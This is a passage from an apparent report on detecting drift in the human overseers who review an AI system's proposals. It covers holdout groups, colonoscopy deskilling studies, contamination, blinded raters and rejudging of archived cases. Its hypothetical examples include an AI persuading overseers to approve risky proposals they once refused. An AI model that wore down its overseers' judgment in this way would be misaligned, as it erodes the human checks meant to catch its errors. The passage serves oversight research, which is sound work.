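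The date of the final session also affects the result. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a Microsoft study of online experiments, distinguishes the appeal of something new, which wears off, from engagement that grows over time, either of which can make an early measurement misleading. In ten of Google's experiments, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve.

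Suppose overseers drift along the same kind of curve, and the laboratory measures 8 points of drift after six months. If the remaining distance to the final level halves every two months, the drift will level off at about 9 points. If it takes a year to halve, the drift will level off at about 27. In an extra session at three months, the expected drift would be about 5.9 points in the first case and 4.3 in the second, a gap of only half a standard error with 20 holdouts. To tell the two cases apart, the laboratory would have to keep both groups going for longer.

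### Colonoscopists before and after AI

The closest real example comes from medicine, where researchers tested doctors without AI after the doctors had worked with it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

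Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the tool on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to let the doctors get used to the tool.

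The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4 per cent) before it was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

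Like Google's post-period, the study compared people under the same conditions, without AI, before and after exposure. It had no unexposed group, because the trial randomised dates instead of doctors and all 19 used the AI on some days. So nobody knows how the detection rate of similar doctors without AI would have changed over the same winter.

### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggests that fatigue or a tighter schedule could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill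 in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* cites earlier research which found that the same examiner's detection rate can vary by more than 10 per cent with time pressure, fatigue, sedation and the mix of patients.

The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they could not fully compare the two groups because the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some of this bias probably remains. She also notes that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera,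 which can strongly affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, suggests the season as another possible explanation.

Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection fell by 12.1 points at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7 per cent, and by less at the two with the lowest. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2 to 22.4. But regression should also have raised the rates at centres that started low, and detection fell at all four. Regression could account for the overall fall only if detection had been unusually high across the centres as a whole that autumn.

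A holdout of doctors at the same centres who never used the AI would have tested all these explanations together. They would have worked through the same season and suspension of screening, and seen similar patients. If their rate had also fallen by 6 points, exposure to AI would have explained none of the drop. If the centres had started using the AI several months apart, those still waiting could have served as a temporary holdout, but all four started within 19 days.

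The holdout group would have had to be large. If it had included as many examinations as the study, the standard error would have grown from 2.3 to 3.2 points, because the change in the holdouts' rate would also have been uncertain. If that rate had stayed the same, the 6-point fall would have been just short of statistical significance, even without allowing for differences between doctors. The published confidence interval does not account for what would have happened without AI, so it makes the effect of exposure look more certain than it is.

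The study also shows why a laboratory can't use its own working overseers as the unexposed group. Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the months afterwards, the same doctors found them in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI and 22.4 per cent without it, so AI appeared to help when only the later examinations were compared. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because working with it had already made doctors worse at the unassisted examinations used for comparison. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. The rate with AI was also lower than the earlier unassisted rate, though not significantly, which is what we would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

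### A second colonoscopy study

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth, whether or not it is an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

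| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. They point out that they tested doctors after the AI was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any loss of skill may be temporary. Both results are also consistent with a modest loss. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure were 0.69 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12).

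This study also had no unexposed group, which matters most for the inexperienced doctors. On average, their last phase came 17 months after their first, and doctors usually improve over their early examinations. If similar doctors without AI would have gained 5 points in that time, a flat result would hide a 5-point loss. An unexposed group can reveal such harm even when the exposed group's scores haven't changed.

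Pedersen and colleagues raise this problem and also see it in a study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that unassisted detection held up over three years of AI use. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues called their findings hypothesis-generating and asked for trials that pay careful attention to control conditions and changes over time.

### What the average leaves out

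With random assignment and enough people, the comparison estimates the average effect of exposure on the overseers' verdicts, but it doesn't explain the effect. Some of the 8 points could be due to carelessness, because random errors push any approval rate towards 50 per cent. Under the flip model, if the working overseers' rate of slips rose from 8 to 10 per cent, their approvals would rise from 25 to about 26 per cent with no change in their views.

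The colonoscopy dispute shows why the reason for a change in overseers can matter. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, argue that once a tool reliably finds growths, doctors may sensibly put less effort into finding them and more into exposing the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. A holdout group would let researchers test whether AI caused the fall in detection, but to test this explanation they would also have to measure how well doctors do the other tasks.

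Subtracting the baseline also removes any error that both groups made from the start. Suppose all 80 overseers wrongly approve requests to copy customer data to a particular supplier because none of them knows the supplier resells it. They approve these requests in both sessions, so neither group changes and the estimated effect is zero. Changes that also reach the holdouts, such as shifts in public opinion about AI, are subtracted from the estimate too.

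An average can also hide changes in a few people. If 12 of the 60 working overseers each became 10 points more permissive and the others didn't change, the average would rise by 2 points, less than one standard error. Those 12 wouldn't stand out individually either when ordinary changes have a standard deviation of 12 points. A 40-point change would stand out, but only if someone looked at individual results. Hohnhold and colleagues also measured learning only across whole groups of users.

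In Norway, six doctors' detection rates fell between the first phase and the last, five rose and two stayed about the same. One of the falls was from 22 of 96 examinations to 3 of 17, and finding a polyp in one more of those 17 would have erased it. To learn about individual overseers, a laboratory would need many more verdicts from each.

Finally, the estimate does not show whether the overseers got better or worse. Suppose the laboratory plants flaws in half of the test proposals and the other half are sound. An 8-point rise in the overall approval rate could mean that the overseers approved 16 points more of the sound proposals and no more of the flawed ones, which would be an improvement, or the reverse. The laboratory can tell which by applying the formula to each half separately. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an AI agent's output to check whether overseers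 catch them, and the same errors could go into both sessions of a holdout study. This works for software bugs, but the laboratory can't sort the cases in advance where people disagree about the right verdict, such as how much risk to customers' privacy is acceptable.

No AI laboratory appears to have reported keeping an unexposed group to compare with its own overseers, though one could be doing so without publishing it. Mitchell and colleagues' main list of safeguards includes enforced breaks and regular practice without AI, but no such group. Cost may be one reason, since a quarter of the qualified staff in the example would do no work on the AI. A laboratory that hires overseers in batches could create a temporary unexposed group more cheaply by drawing lots to decide which recruits start work with the AI immediately and which start six months later.

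## Keeping the comparison group unexposed and competent

A holdout group can be a poor comparison for two reasons. AI output may reach its members despite the separation (contamination), or its members may be unable to judge the cases on which the laboratory most needs a second opinion. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, because people with little exposure to AI can seldom review difficult software changes.

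### Three levels of unexposure

A person may be unexposed to AI altogether, to the system the laboratory supervises, or only to AI output on the subject of the cases.

People who have never used AI are becoming scarcer. About half of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Non-users tend to be older. Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 and 55 per cent of those aged 30 to 49 use ChatGPT, compared with 19 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

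Skilled staff are even harder to find. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, paid 57 experienced programmers to work on their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. These programmers only had to give up AI for some tasks, whereas a strict holdout group would need people who had never used it.

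People unexposed to one particular system are easier to recruit. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) reports that 24 per cent of Americans use Google's Gemini and 6 per cent use Anthropic's Claude, and hardly anyone outside a laboratory has used a model before its release. But people who avoid one system and use other chatbots may already have changed in ways that all chatbots cause, in which case the comparison measures only what this system adds.

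The laboratory can most easily find people who use AI but have never read its output on the subject they judge. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has probably not learned from it that copied data rarely leaks, so this group is a reasonable comparison for beliefs and standards about data. It is a worse comparison for vigilance, because the AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked less after repeated success, and that habit could carry over from recipes to security reviews.

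### Exposure through other people

People who avoid chatbots can still pick up their habits at second hand. The best evidence concerns vocabulary and comes from *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), since extended to April 2026. The researchers searched 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted talk for words that ChatGPT favours. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed the same course before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than expected in science and technology podcasts. Its use later fell below the expected level, perhaps because people recognised it as a sign of AI writing, but "boast" and "meticulous" stayed common.

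Podcast speakers may use ChatGPT themselves, so Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary, which suggests that a laboratory cannot rely on holdouts to report whether AI has influenced them.

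Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a smaller change in 17 podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common after 2022 and six became rarer, while a comparison set of synonyms showed no significant overall change. They leave open whether AI was the cause.

None of this shows that people who never use AI absorb its influence from those who do. For that claim, Yakura and colleagues rely on a simulated network in which a word favoured by one highly connected speaker reached people who had no contact with that speaker. A change of vocabulary also doesn't imply a change of standards, since someone can start saying "delve" without becoming more willing to approve a risky proposal. Inside a laboratory there is a more obvious route for influence, because working overseers may repeat the AI's arguments to holdouts over lunch, and a good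 argument stays nearly as persuasive when repeated.

### When part of the effect leaks

Let E be the effect of exposure on the working overseers, T the background trend that would have moved everyone anyway, and c the share of the effect that reaches the holdouts. The working overseers change by T + E and the holdouts by T + cE. Subtracting one from the other gives

measured difference = (1 − c) × E.

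Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, gives the example of a diet trial in which the control group hears about the diet and adopts it, making the diet look less effective than it is. In the same way, if the AI's influence reaches the unexposed group at a laboratory, exposure looks less influential than it is.

In the earlier example, the working overseers' approval rate rose by 12 points and the holdouts' by 4. Every row of this table fits those two figures exactly.

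| Share of the effect that leaks (c) | True effect of exposure (E) | Background trend (T) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | +4 points |
| A quarter | 10.7 points | +1.3 points |
| Half | 16 points | −4 points |
| Three quarters | 32 points | −20 points |

The row with no leak gives the earlier estimate. If half the effect leaked to the holdouts, overseers would have become stricter without the AI, perhaps after news of a data theft, but the AI more than offset this by raising approvals 16 points. That would be far more worrying, and it is consistent with the data. Hiring more holdouts would not help, because the effect would leak to them too.

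A second holdout group in another city, whose members never meet the working overseers, could help. Suppose its approval rate does not change. If the background trend is the same in both places and nothing has leaked to the distant group, the trend is zero, the effect is 12 points, and a third of it reached the local holdouts. If the distant group's rate also rose by 4 points, the laboratory would learn much less, because equal leaks to both groups would look the same as a shared background trend with no leak.

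If the laboratory knows which holdouts were exposed, it can correct the estimate. If 4 of the 20 holdouts used the AI as heavily as the working overseers, the groups differ in exposure by 80 percentage points rather than 100, and an estimate of 8 points becomes 8 / 0.8 = 10 points. In the simulations in *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, this kind of correction gave less biased results than the standard analyses. But it depends on accurate records, and logs don't show what holdouts hear from colleagues.

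Researchers often avoid contamination by assigning whole groups, such as schools or clinics, instead of individuals. The same simulations showed that this can produce as much bias as assigning individuals, or more. It also requires more people. *Contamination*, which compares the two approaches, concludes that trials of individuals can tolerate a surprisingly large leak before they become the less efficient choice. If a fraction c of the effect leaks to the comparison group, a trial of individuals needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many people. If the laboratory instead assigned teams of ten, and changes within a team had a correlation of 0.05, it would need 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many. Assigning individuals therefore needs fewer people until about 17 per cent of the effect leaks. This calculation covers only the chance of detecting some effect, and the leak would still make the estimate of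 its size too low.

### Cases that unaided people cannot judge

A comparison group that has been fully isolated from the AI may still be no help with the hardest proposals. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, found that an AI rater was more accurate than people when it was highly confident, and that people did better only when it was unsure. The researchers therefore gave their later raters only the 611 cases on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower.

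If a laboratory compares its exposed and unexposed groups only on cases that unaided people can judge, it may underestimate drift. Drift may affect judgments least on those cases, because overseers can check the AI's account against their own understanding. Suppose the unexposed group can judge 120 of 200 proposals, and exposure raises the approval rate by 8 percentage points on those and by 20 points on the other 80. The average increase is 12.8 points, but the comparison would show 8. Nobody has measured whether drift is larger on harder cases.

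Including the hard cases creates a different problem, because the laboratory might mistake learning for harm. Six months of reading AI explanations may teach the working overseers to understand code that baffled both groups at the start. They would then approve sound proposals that the holdouts reject because they still can't understand the code.

Less accurate judges can still catch errors that more accurate ones miss. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks relevant to AI safety. People who had AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. The study concerns immediate help, not drift, but its experimental results are a reason to check which errors each group catches before dismissing the holdouts for a lower score.

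### Keeping holdouts competent

The laboratory could test each new recruit during their first week, before they see any of the system's output, so that nobody has to stay unexposed for long. But recruits differ from experienced overseers in many other ways, so it is fairer to compare this year's working overseers with their own first-week results. This comparison does not settle whether inexperienced judges should be trusted over experienced ones.

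Drawing lots for when each recruit starts work with the AI keeps a comparison group going for longer. With 24 recruits and four starting dates two months apart, 18 have started after five months and six are still waiting. Each date gives a fresh comparison, but after six months nobody is left waiting, so the method cannot detect slower changes. The recruits who are waiting also need real cases to review, and should not sit beside those who have started.

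Holdouts could instead read a small, recorded amount of AI output, enough to keep up with the kind of proposals it makes. If overseers change quickly at first and then level off, as Google's users did, a tenth of the exposure causes more than a tenth of the effect. For example, if the remaining distance to the final level halves every two months, six months of full exposure produces 87.5 per cent of the eventual change, and a tenth of that exposure produces about 18.8 per cent. The holdouts would then change roughly 21 per cent as much as the fully exposed overseers, and an 8-point effect would appear as 6.3 points when the two groups are compared.

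Cases with known answers, such as software with planted bugs, show whether holdouts can do the job. The laboratory should use the baseline session to decide whose verdicts to count, because dropping holdouts who do badly in the final session may remove the ones who changed most. People also have to write the test cases and the explanations of the answers, because AI-written ones would expose the holdouts to AI.

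An expert in one field may still be able to rule something out when a proposal spans several. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease but can say that it is not a heart condition. They show that such partial answers are enough to evaluate an AI. If a question has four options and the expert rules out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random, an AI that answers wrongly will pick the ruled-out option a third of the time. An AI whose answers match ruled-out options in 5 per cent of questions is therefore wrong in about 15 per cent. Holdouts from different fields could similarly each look for a reason to refuse a proposal. They could show that working overseers had approved something they should have refused, but finding no reason to refuse would not show that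 the proposal was safe.

### Sequestered juries

Courts have long isolated jurors to protect their judgment. Sequestered jurors stay together, usually in a hotel, while officers keep news coverage and outsiders away. Welty's *Jury Sequestration* describes the practice as rare, expensive and unpopular. Sequestering the jury in the O. J. Simpson trial cost nearly $3 million, and the jurors revolted against the restrictions. Jurors also tend to drop out of sequestered trials by pleading personal hardship. The National Center for State Courts advises sequestering juries only in the most serious cases and for the shortest possible time.

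There is little evidence that sequestration improves verdicts. In 1995 New York allowed judges to send jurors home during deliberations in most criminal cases, and the predicted increase in mistrials did not occur. Mistrials are a crude measure, since a juror can read about a case without anyone finding out. But if courts struggle to isolate twelve people for the length of a trial, a laboratory is unlikely to manage it with 20 employees for a year. North Carolina also permits partial sequestration, in which jurors stay together during the day and sleep at home. A laboratory could more easily arrange something like this, with a separate office and computers that block AI tools, but it would leave evenings and weekends uncontrolled.

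### Blinded raters

Medical researchers usually protect an assessor's judgment by withholding one fact, such as which patients received the drug. The assessor otherwise leads an ordinary life and sees each patient normally. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) combined 83 trials that allowed a comparison of blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial. The odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.86 times that from blinded ones, which made treatments look more effective. If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 30 per cent, unblinded ones would typically have found a cut of about 40 per cent. Pitre and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as moderate.

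The bias seems to depend on how much judgment an outcome requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a larger exaggeration for subjective yes-or-no outcomes (a ratio of 0.64) and almost none for subjective and objective outcomes combined. Approving or refusing a proposal is closer to a subjective outcome.

Psychiatric trials often use central raters, who interview patients by telephone or video from outside the clinic. *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis* estimates that eight to ten central raters could replace 60 to 75 raters at 30 clinics, making it practical to train them all to the same standard. Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues (2010), in *Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial*, had a clinic rater and a central rater each interview the same patients. Clinic raters counted 28 per cent of patients on placebo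 as having responded to treatment, compared with 14 per cent for central raters. Clinic raters had also scored some patients as ill enough to enter the trial when central raters had not. Among patients whom both considered eligible, the two sets of scores did not differ significantly. Kobak worked for MedAvante, a company that supplied central raters.

Later results are less encouraging. Khan, Faucett and Brown (2014), in *Magnitude of change with antidepressants and placebo in antidepressant clinical trials*, cite a trial in which clinic raters detected a benefit from a drug combination and central raters did not, though nobody knows which group was right. They also compared four trials at their own centre. In two, outside monitors reviewed recordings of the clinic raters' interviews to keep the interviews to a standard format. Patients on antidepressants improved by about the same amount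 either way, but patients on placebo improved by 11.5 points with monitoring and 5.4 without, so the drugs' advantage nearly disappeared in the monitored trials. The study covered only 148 patients, and those in the monitored trials were more severely ill at the start, but it still gives reason not to assume that standardising judges makes them better.

Blinding can also fail without the raters noticing. *Do Central Raters Remain Blinded in a Large Psychedelic Clinical Trial?* (Muniz, 2025) describes a trial of LSD for anxiety in which raters stated after each telephone interview whether they thought the patient had received the drug. In over 80 per cent of 1,586 questionnaires, raters said they could not tell, but that total includes interviews held before dosing, when there was nothing to detect. Four weeks after the dose, the figure was 71 per cent, and in 12 per cent of interviews the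 rater felt certain that the patient had received LSD. Muniz works for the drug's developer. Raters who report uncertainty may also have responded to cues unknowingly, as the people in Yakura's experiment did.

A laboratory could have raters assess the reasons overseers give for their verdicts without knowing which group each overseer belongs to. Working overseers may have picked up the AI's phrases, which would reveal their group, so the laboratory should ask raters to guess the group and check how often they are right. The holdouts would still know that they are the comparison group and may refuse more proposals to show their independence.

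### Cost, dropout and consent

If each holdout costs the laboratory $150,000 a year, 20 of them cost $3 million a year. A programmer who spends a year as a holdout, without AI tools, may also be less attractive to the next employer.

The laboratory should therefore tell candidates about these drawbacks before they agree to join, and let them leave without penalty. It can control their work computers but has little right to inspect their phones. If it punished them for using AI at home, they would probably leave that use out of their diaries, and the laboratory would lose its best information about contamination.

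Some holdouts will leave if they are free to, and those who leave may not be typical. METR thinks its study understates how much AI speeds up programmers, because the programmers who expected the most from AI were the most likely to stay away. Similarly, the holdouts who like AI might also be those whose standards were relaxing fastest. Suppose 15 holdouts stay and rise by 2 points, while five leave after rising by 10. The whole group rose by 4 points on average, but the laboratory measures only the 2-point rise among those who stayed, so it estimates the effect of exposure at 10 points instead of 8. It can limit this error by asking people to judge the final set of cases on the day they leave, before they start using the AI.

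## Rejudging old cases to check for drift

A laboratory that cannot spare anyone for a holdout group can still run a drift audit. The overseers rejudge a fixed set of old cases, called the reference set, and the laboratory compares their new verdicts with a stored record of their earlier ones, called the snapshot. Testing organisations have worked on this method for more than twenty years, because people who mark written exam answers can also become stricter or more lenient without noticing.

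### Trend scoring

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils across the United States and reports whether they do better than earlier pupils did. In 2022, 128 trained scorers marked about two million written answers in mathematics. If they had been more lenient than the scorers of 2019, pupils would have appeared to improve without knowing any more. To check for this, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, uses trend scoring, in which current scorers mark a pool of answers from the previous assessment and staff compare the new scores with the old ones.

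A laboratory could copy the procedure almost step by step. It would store a few hundred proposals with the overseers' verdicts, along with the instructions, time limit and AI justifications they had, to reproduce the conditions later. It would then mix these proposals, unmarked, into the overseers' ordinary work, tabulate the new verdicts against the old, and test whether they have shifted in one direction. If they have, it would retrain the overseers or stop relying on the cases concerned.

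The unmarked cases need not take much time. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes an English assessment in which experts had already scored 5 per cent of the answers, and nothing distinguished these from the rest. At that rate, an overseer who judges 40 proposals a day would see two reference cases among them and finish 200 in 20 weeks.

NCES's *t statistics* explains the test for a shift. Staff subtract the old score from the new one for each answer and average the differences. They then divide that average, D, by its standard error:

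t = D / (s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of answers. If t fell outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, scorers stopped work until their trainer and supervisor had agreed on a remedy, usually a discussion of some answers or retraining. With so narrow a range, about 15 per cent of comparisons raised an alarm when nothing was wrong. But a false alarm cost only a pause, while a missed shift could distort the reported trend.

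NCES also checks how often old and new scores match exactly. For questions with two or three possible scores, agreement across years should be within 8 percentage points of the agreement between two scorers in the earlier year. This allowance is generous for a laboratory checking its overseers. In the flip model with an 8 per cent error rate, overseers agree with themselves 85.3 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. With an 8-point allowance, agreement could fall to 77.3 per cent before anyone investigated, and by then about 11 per cent of their settled views would have changed.

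According to NAEP's *Scoring Monitoring*, when agreement is too low, trainers consult subject specialists to find out whether the training is at fault or particular scorers need help. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a report from the testing organisation ETS, describes two further remedies if the problem persists. Analysts can treat the question as a different question at each date, which removes it from the comparison, or in extreme cases drop it altogether.

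### How much scorers drift

Most studies find some drift. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews research in which 16 judges marked the work of 8,285 pupils and their strictness changed significantly over seven days. In another study, some scorers of a clinical skills test who had seemed stable over days or weeks drifted over three months. Park gives no typical size for these changes.

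Retraining helped only partly in the studies Park reviews. In one, immediate feedback seemed to draw scorers towards the average, but a controlled test did not confirm the improvement. Another study measured each scorer's strictness and adjusted the scores for it. The adjustment worked for a month or two, but after five or six months it was useless or made the scores worse. A laboratory that corrects for an overseer's leniency would therefore have to remeasure it every few months.

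Large groups can look steadier than their members. In the English assessment, 1,329 scorers gave 644,670 scores to answers that experts had already scored, using a scale from 0 to 2. Their scores differed from the experts' by 0.15 points on average. The group's accuracy did not change over time, but individual scorers' accuracy varied significantly from day to day. The scores came an average of about 16 days after a scorer had started, so the study cannot show what happens over a year. It also didn't test what happens when someone tries to persuade scorers that a poor answer is good.

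Park also simulated two kinds of drift. Changes in scorers' strictness had little effect on how accurately a statistical model categorized essays, but changes in their ability to tell good essays from bad ones had a larger effect. This is probably because the model estimates each scorer's strictness and can adjust for it, but can't recover a distinction the scorer failed to make. Similarly, a laboratory would find it easier to correct for overseers who had become uniformly lenient than for overseers who had lost their skill at finding flaws.

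### How sampling creates false drift

An audit can report drift when nobody has changed, because of how the auditor chose the cases. In a new example archive of 1,000 proposals, the overseers' settled view is to approve 200 and refuse 800. Under the flip model, each verdict goes against the settled view with probability 0.08. The overseers approve 184 of the 200 and, by mistake, 64 of the 800, so the archive contains 248 approvals and 752 refusals.

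The auditor wants plenty of both verdicts and draws 100 recorded approvals and 100 recorded refusals. If the overseers' views have not changed, they will produce roughly these results:

| Recorded verdict | Approved on rejudging | Refused on rejudging |
|---|---|---|
| 100 approvals | 70 | 30 |
| 100 refusals | 10 | 90 |
| All 200 | 80 | 120 |

The overseers' approval rate has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent, so they seem to have become stricter. NCES's formula gives a t of about −3.2, more than twice the permitted limit. The share of changed verdicts also looks too high, at 19.7 per cent, when noise alone produces 14.7 per cent across the whole archive. Someone who applied the flip model to the difference would conclude that 7 per cent of the overseers' views had changed.

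About a quarter of the recorded approvals were mistakes, and the overseers now refuse most of those proposals. Across the whole archive, the approval rate stays the same, because about 74 old approvals become refusals and about 74 old refusals become approvals. But the auditor drew 40 per cent of the approvals and only 13 per cent of the refusals, so the sample contains far more approvals that become refusals than the reverse.

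The remedy is to weight each group by its share of the archive. Overseers approved 70.3 per cent of the old approvals, which make up 24.8 per cent of the archive, and 9.8 per cent of the old refusals, which make up 75.2 per cent:

0.248 × 70.3 + 0.752 × 9.8 = 24.8 per cent.

This equals the recorded approval rate, so the apparent drift disappears. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, caution that reweighting gives the right answer on average but doesn't guarantee that the usual significance tests will work. The auditor should calculate the uncertainty within each group and combine the two, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points in this example.

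The same sample could also hide real drift. If an AI persuaded the overseers to accept 153 of the 800 proposals they used to refuse, their approval rate across the archive would rise from 24.8 to 37.7 per cent. But in the auditor's sample they would approve about 74 of the 100 old approvals and 26 of the old refusals, so the total would stay at 100.

Other common statistics have similar problems. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of scores agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) calculates kappa for a question scored 0 or 1. In its example, scorers confirm an original 1 nine times in ten and an original 0 six times in ten, and these rates stay constant. In the original year, 80 per cent of answers received a 1.

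| Share of the sample with an original score of 1 | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 0.525 |
| 80% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.41 |

The scoring is identical in every row, yet exact agreement rises as kappa falls. An auditor who looked only at kappa might retrain the scorers in the last row, although they have the highest exact agreement of the three.

Drawing cases in the same proportions as the archive avoids these errors, but McClellan and colleagues point out that rare scores then hardly appear in the sample. If overseers had refused only 20 of 1,000 proposals, a proportional sample of 100 would contain about two refusals, and the laboratory would learn almost nothing about whether overseers still recognised the most dangerous proposals.

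### Comparing cases with the same old verdict

Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a method that works with any sampling plan but requires that another scorer also scored some of the answers at the original date. The analyst takes all the answers that first received a particular score, such as 2, and compares their second scores from the original date with their new scores. The number of answers with a 2 that the analyst chose to include can't cause a difference between the two sets. The analyst repeats this for each possible score, weights the differences by how common each score was originally, and adds them up.

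In the archive example, a second overseer at the original date would have approved about 70 per cent of the recorded approvals, so a 70 per cent approval rate on rejudging them shows no drift. Suppose overseers now accept 5 per cent of the proposals they used to refuse. They would approve 71.4 per cent of the old approvals instead of 70.3, and 13.9 per cent of the old refusals instead of 9.8. Weighting each group by its share of the archive gives a rise of 3.4 points, which is the real change. The raw approval rate in the balanced sample would still fall from 50 to 43 per cent.

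Donoghue and Sgammato tested the method on simulated scores under 78,750 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 repetitions of each. The usual test raised false alarms far too often when the sample contained equal numbers of each score, and worked properly only when the sample kept the original proportions of scores. The six versions of the new method raised false alarms about 1 to 2 per cent of the time on average, whatever the sampling plan. They detected real changes in scoring 75 to 79 per cent of the time on average. These figures depend on how the simulations generated scores, and detection was much worse with small samples. In the archive example, with 100 approvals and 100 refusals at each date, the standard error is 3.5 points, about as large as the drift.

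A laboratory has to collect the second verdicts when it takes the snapshot, because it can't go back for them later.

### Memory and the wish to be consistent

NAEP's scorers usually rejudge answers that someone else scored years earlier, so they have no old score to remember. An overseer who rejudges their own cases may remember the verdict or the argument behind it, and may repeat the verdict to avoid looking inconsistent. The laboratory could give each overseer a colleague's old cases, but then differences between the two overseers would look like drift.

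Memory can make overseers look steadier than they are, but it can also create false drift as it fades. Suppose overseers contradict themselves on 14.7 per cent of the cases they don't recognise. After a week they recognise half the cases and repeat their old verdicts on them, so the laboratory measures a noise floor of about 7.4 per cent. After a year they recognise only a tenth, and disagreement rises to 13.2 per cent. The flip model would attribute this rise to a change in about 7 per cent of their views, even though they have only forgotten more of the cases.

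In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design that can measure such effects. It splits people into four groups, some of which take a test both before and after a treatment, while others take it only afterwards. At a laboratory, the test is the reference set and the treatment is six months of work with the AI. The table gives invented results.

| Judged the reference set at the start | Worked with the AI | Approval rate at the end |
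|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Yes | No | 25% |
| No | Yes | 37% |
| No | No | 25% |

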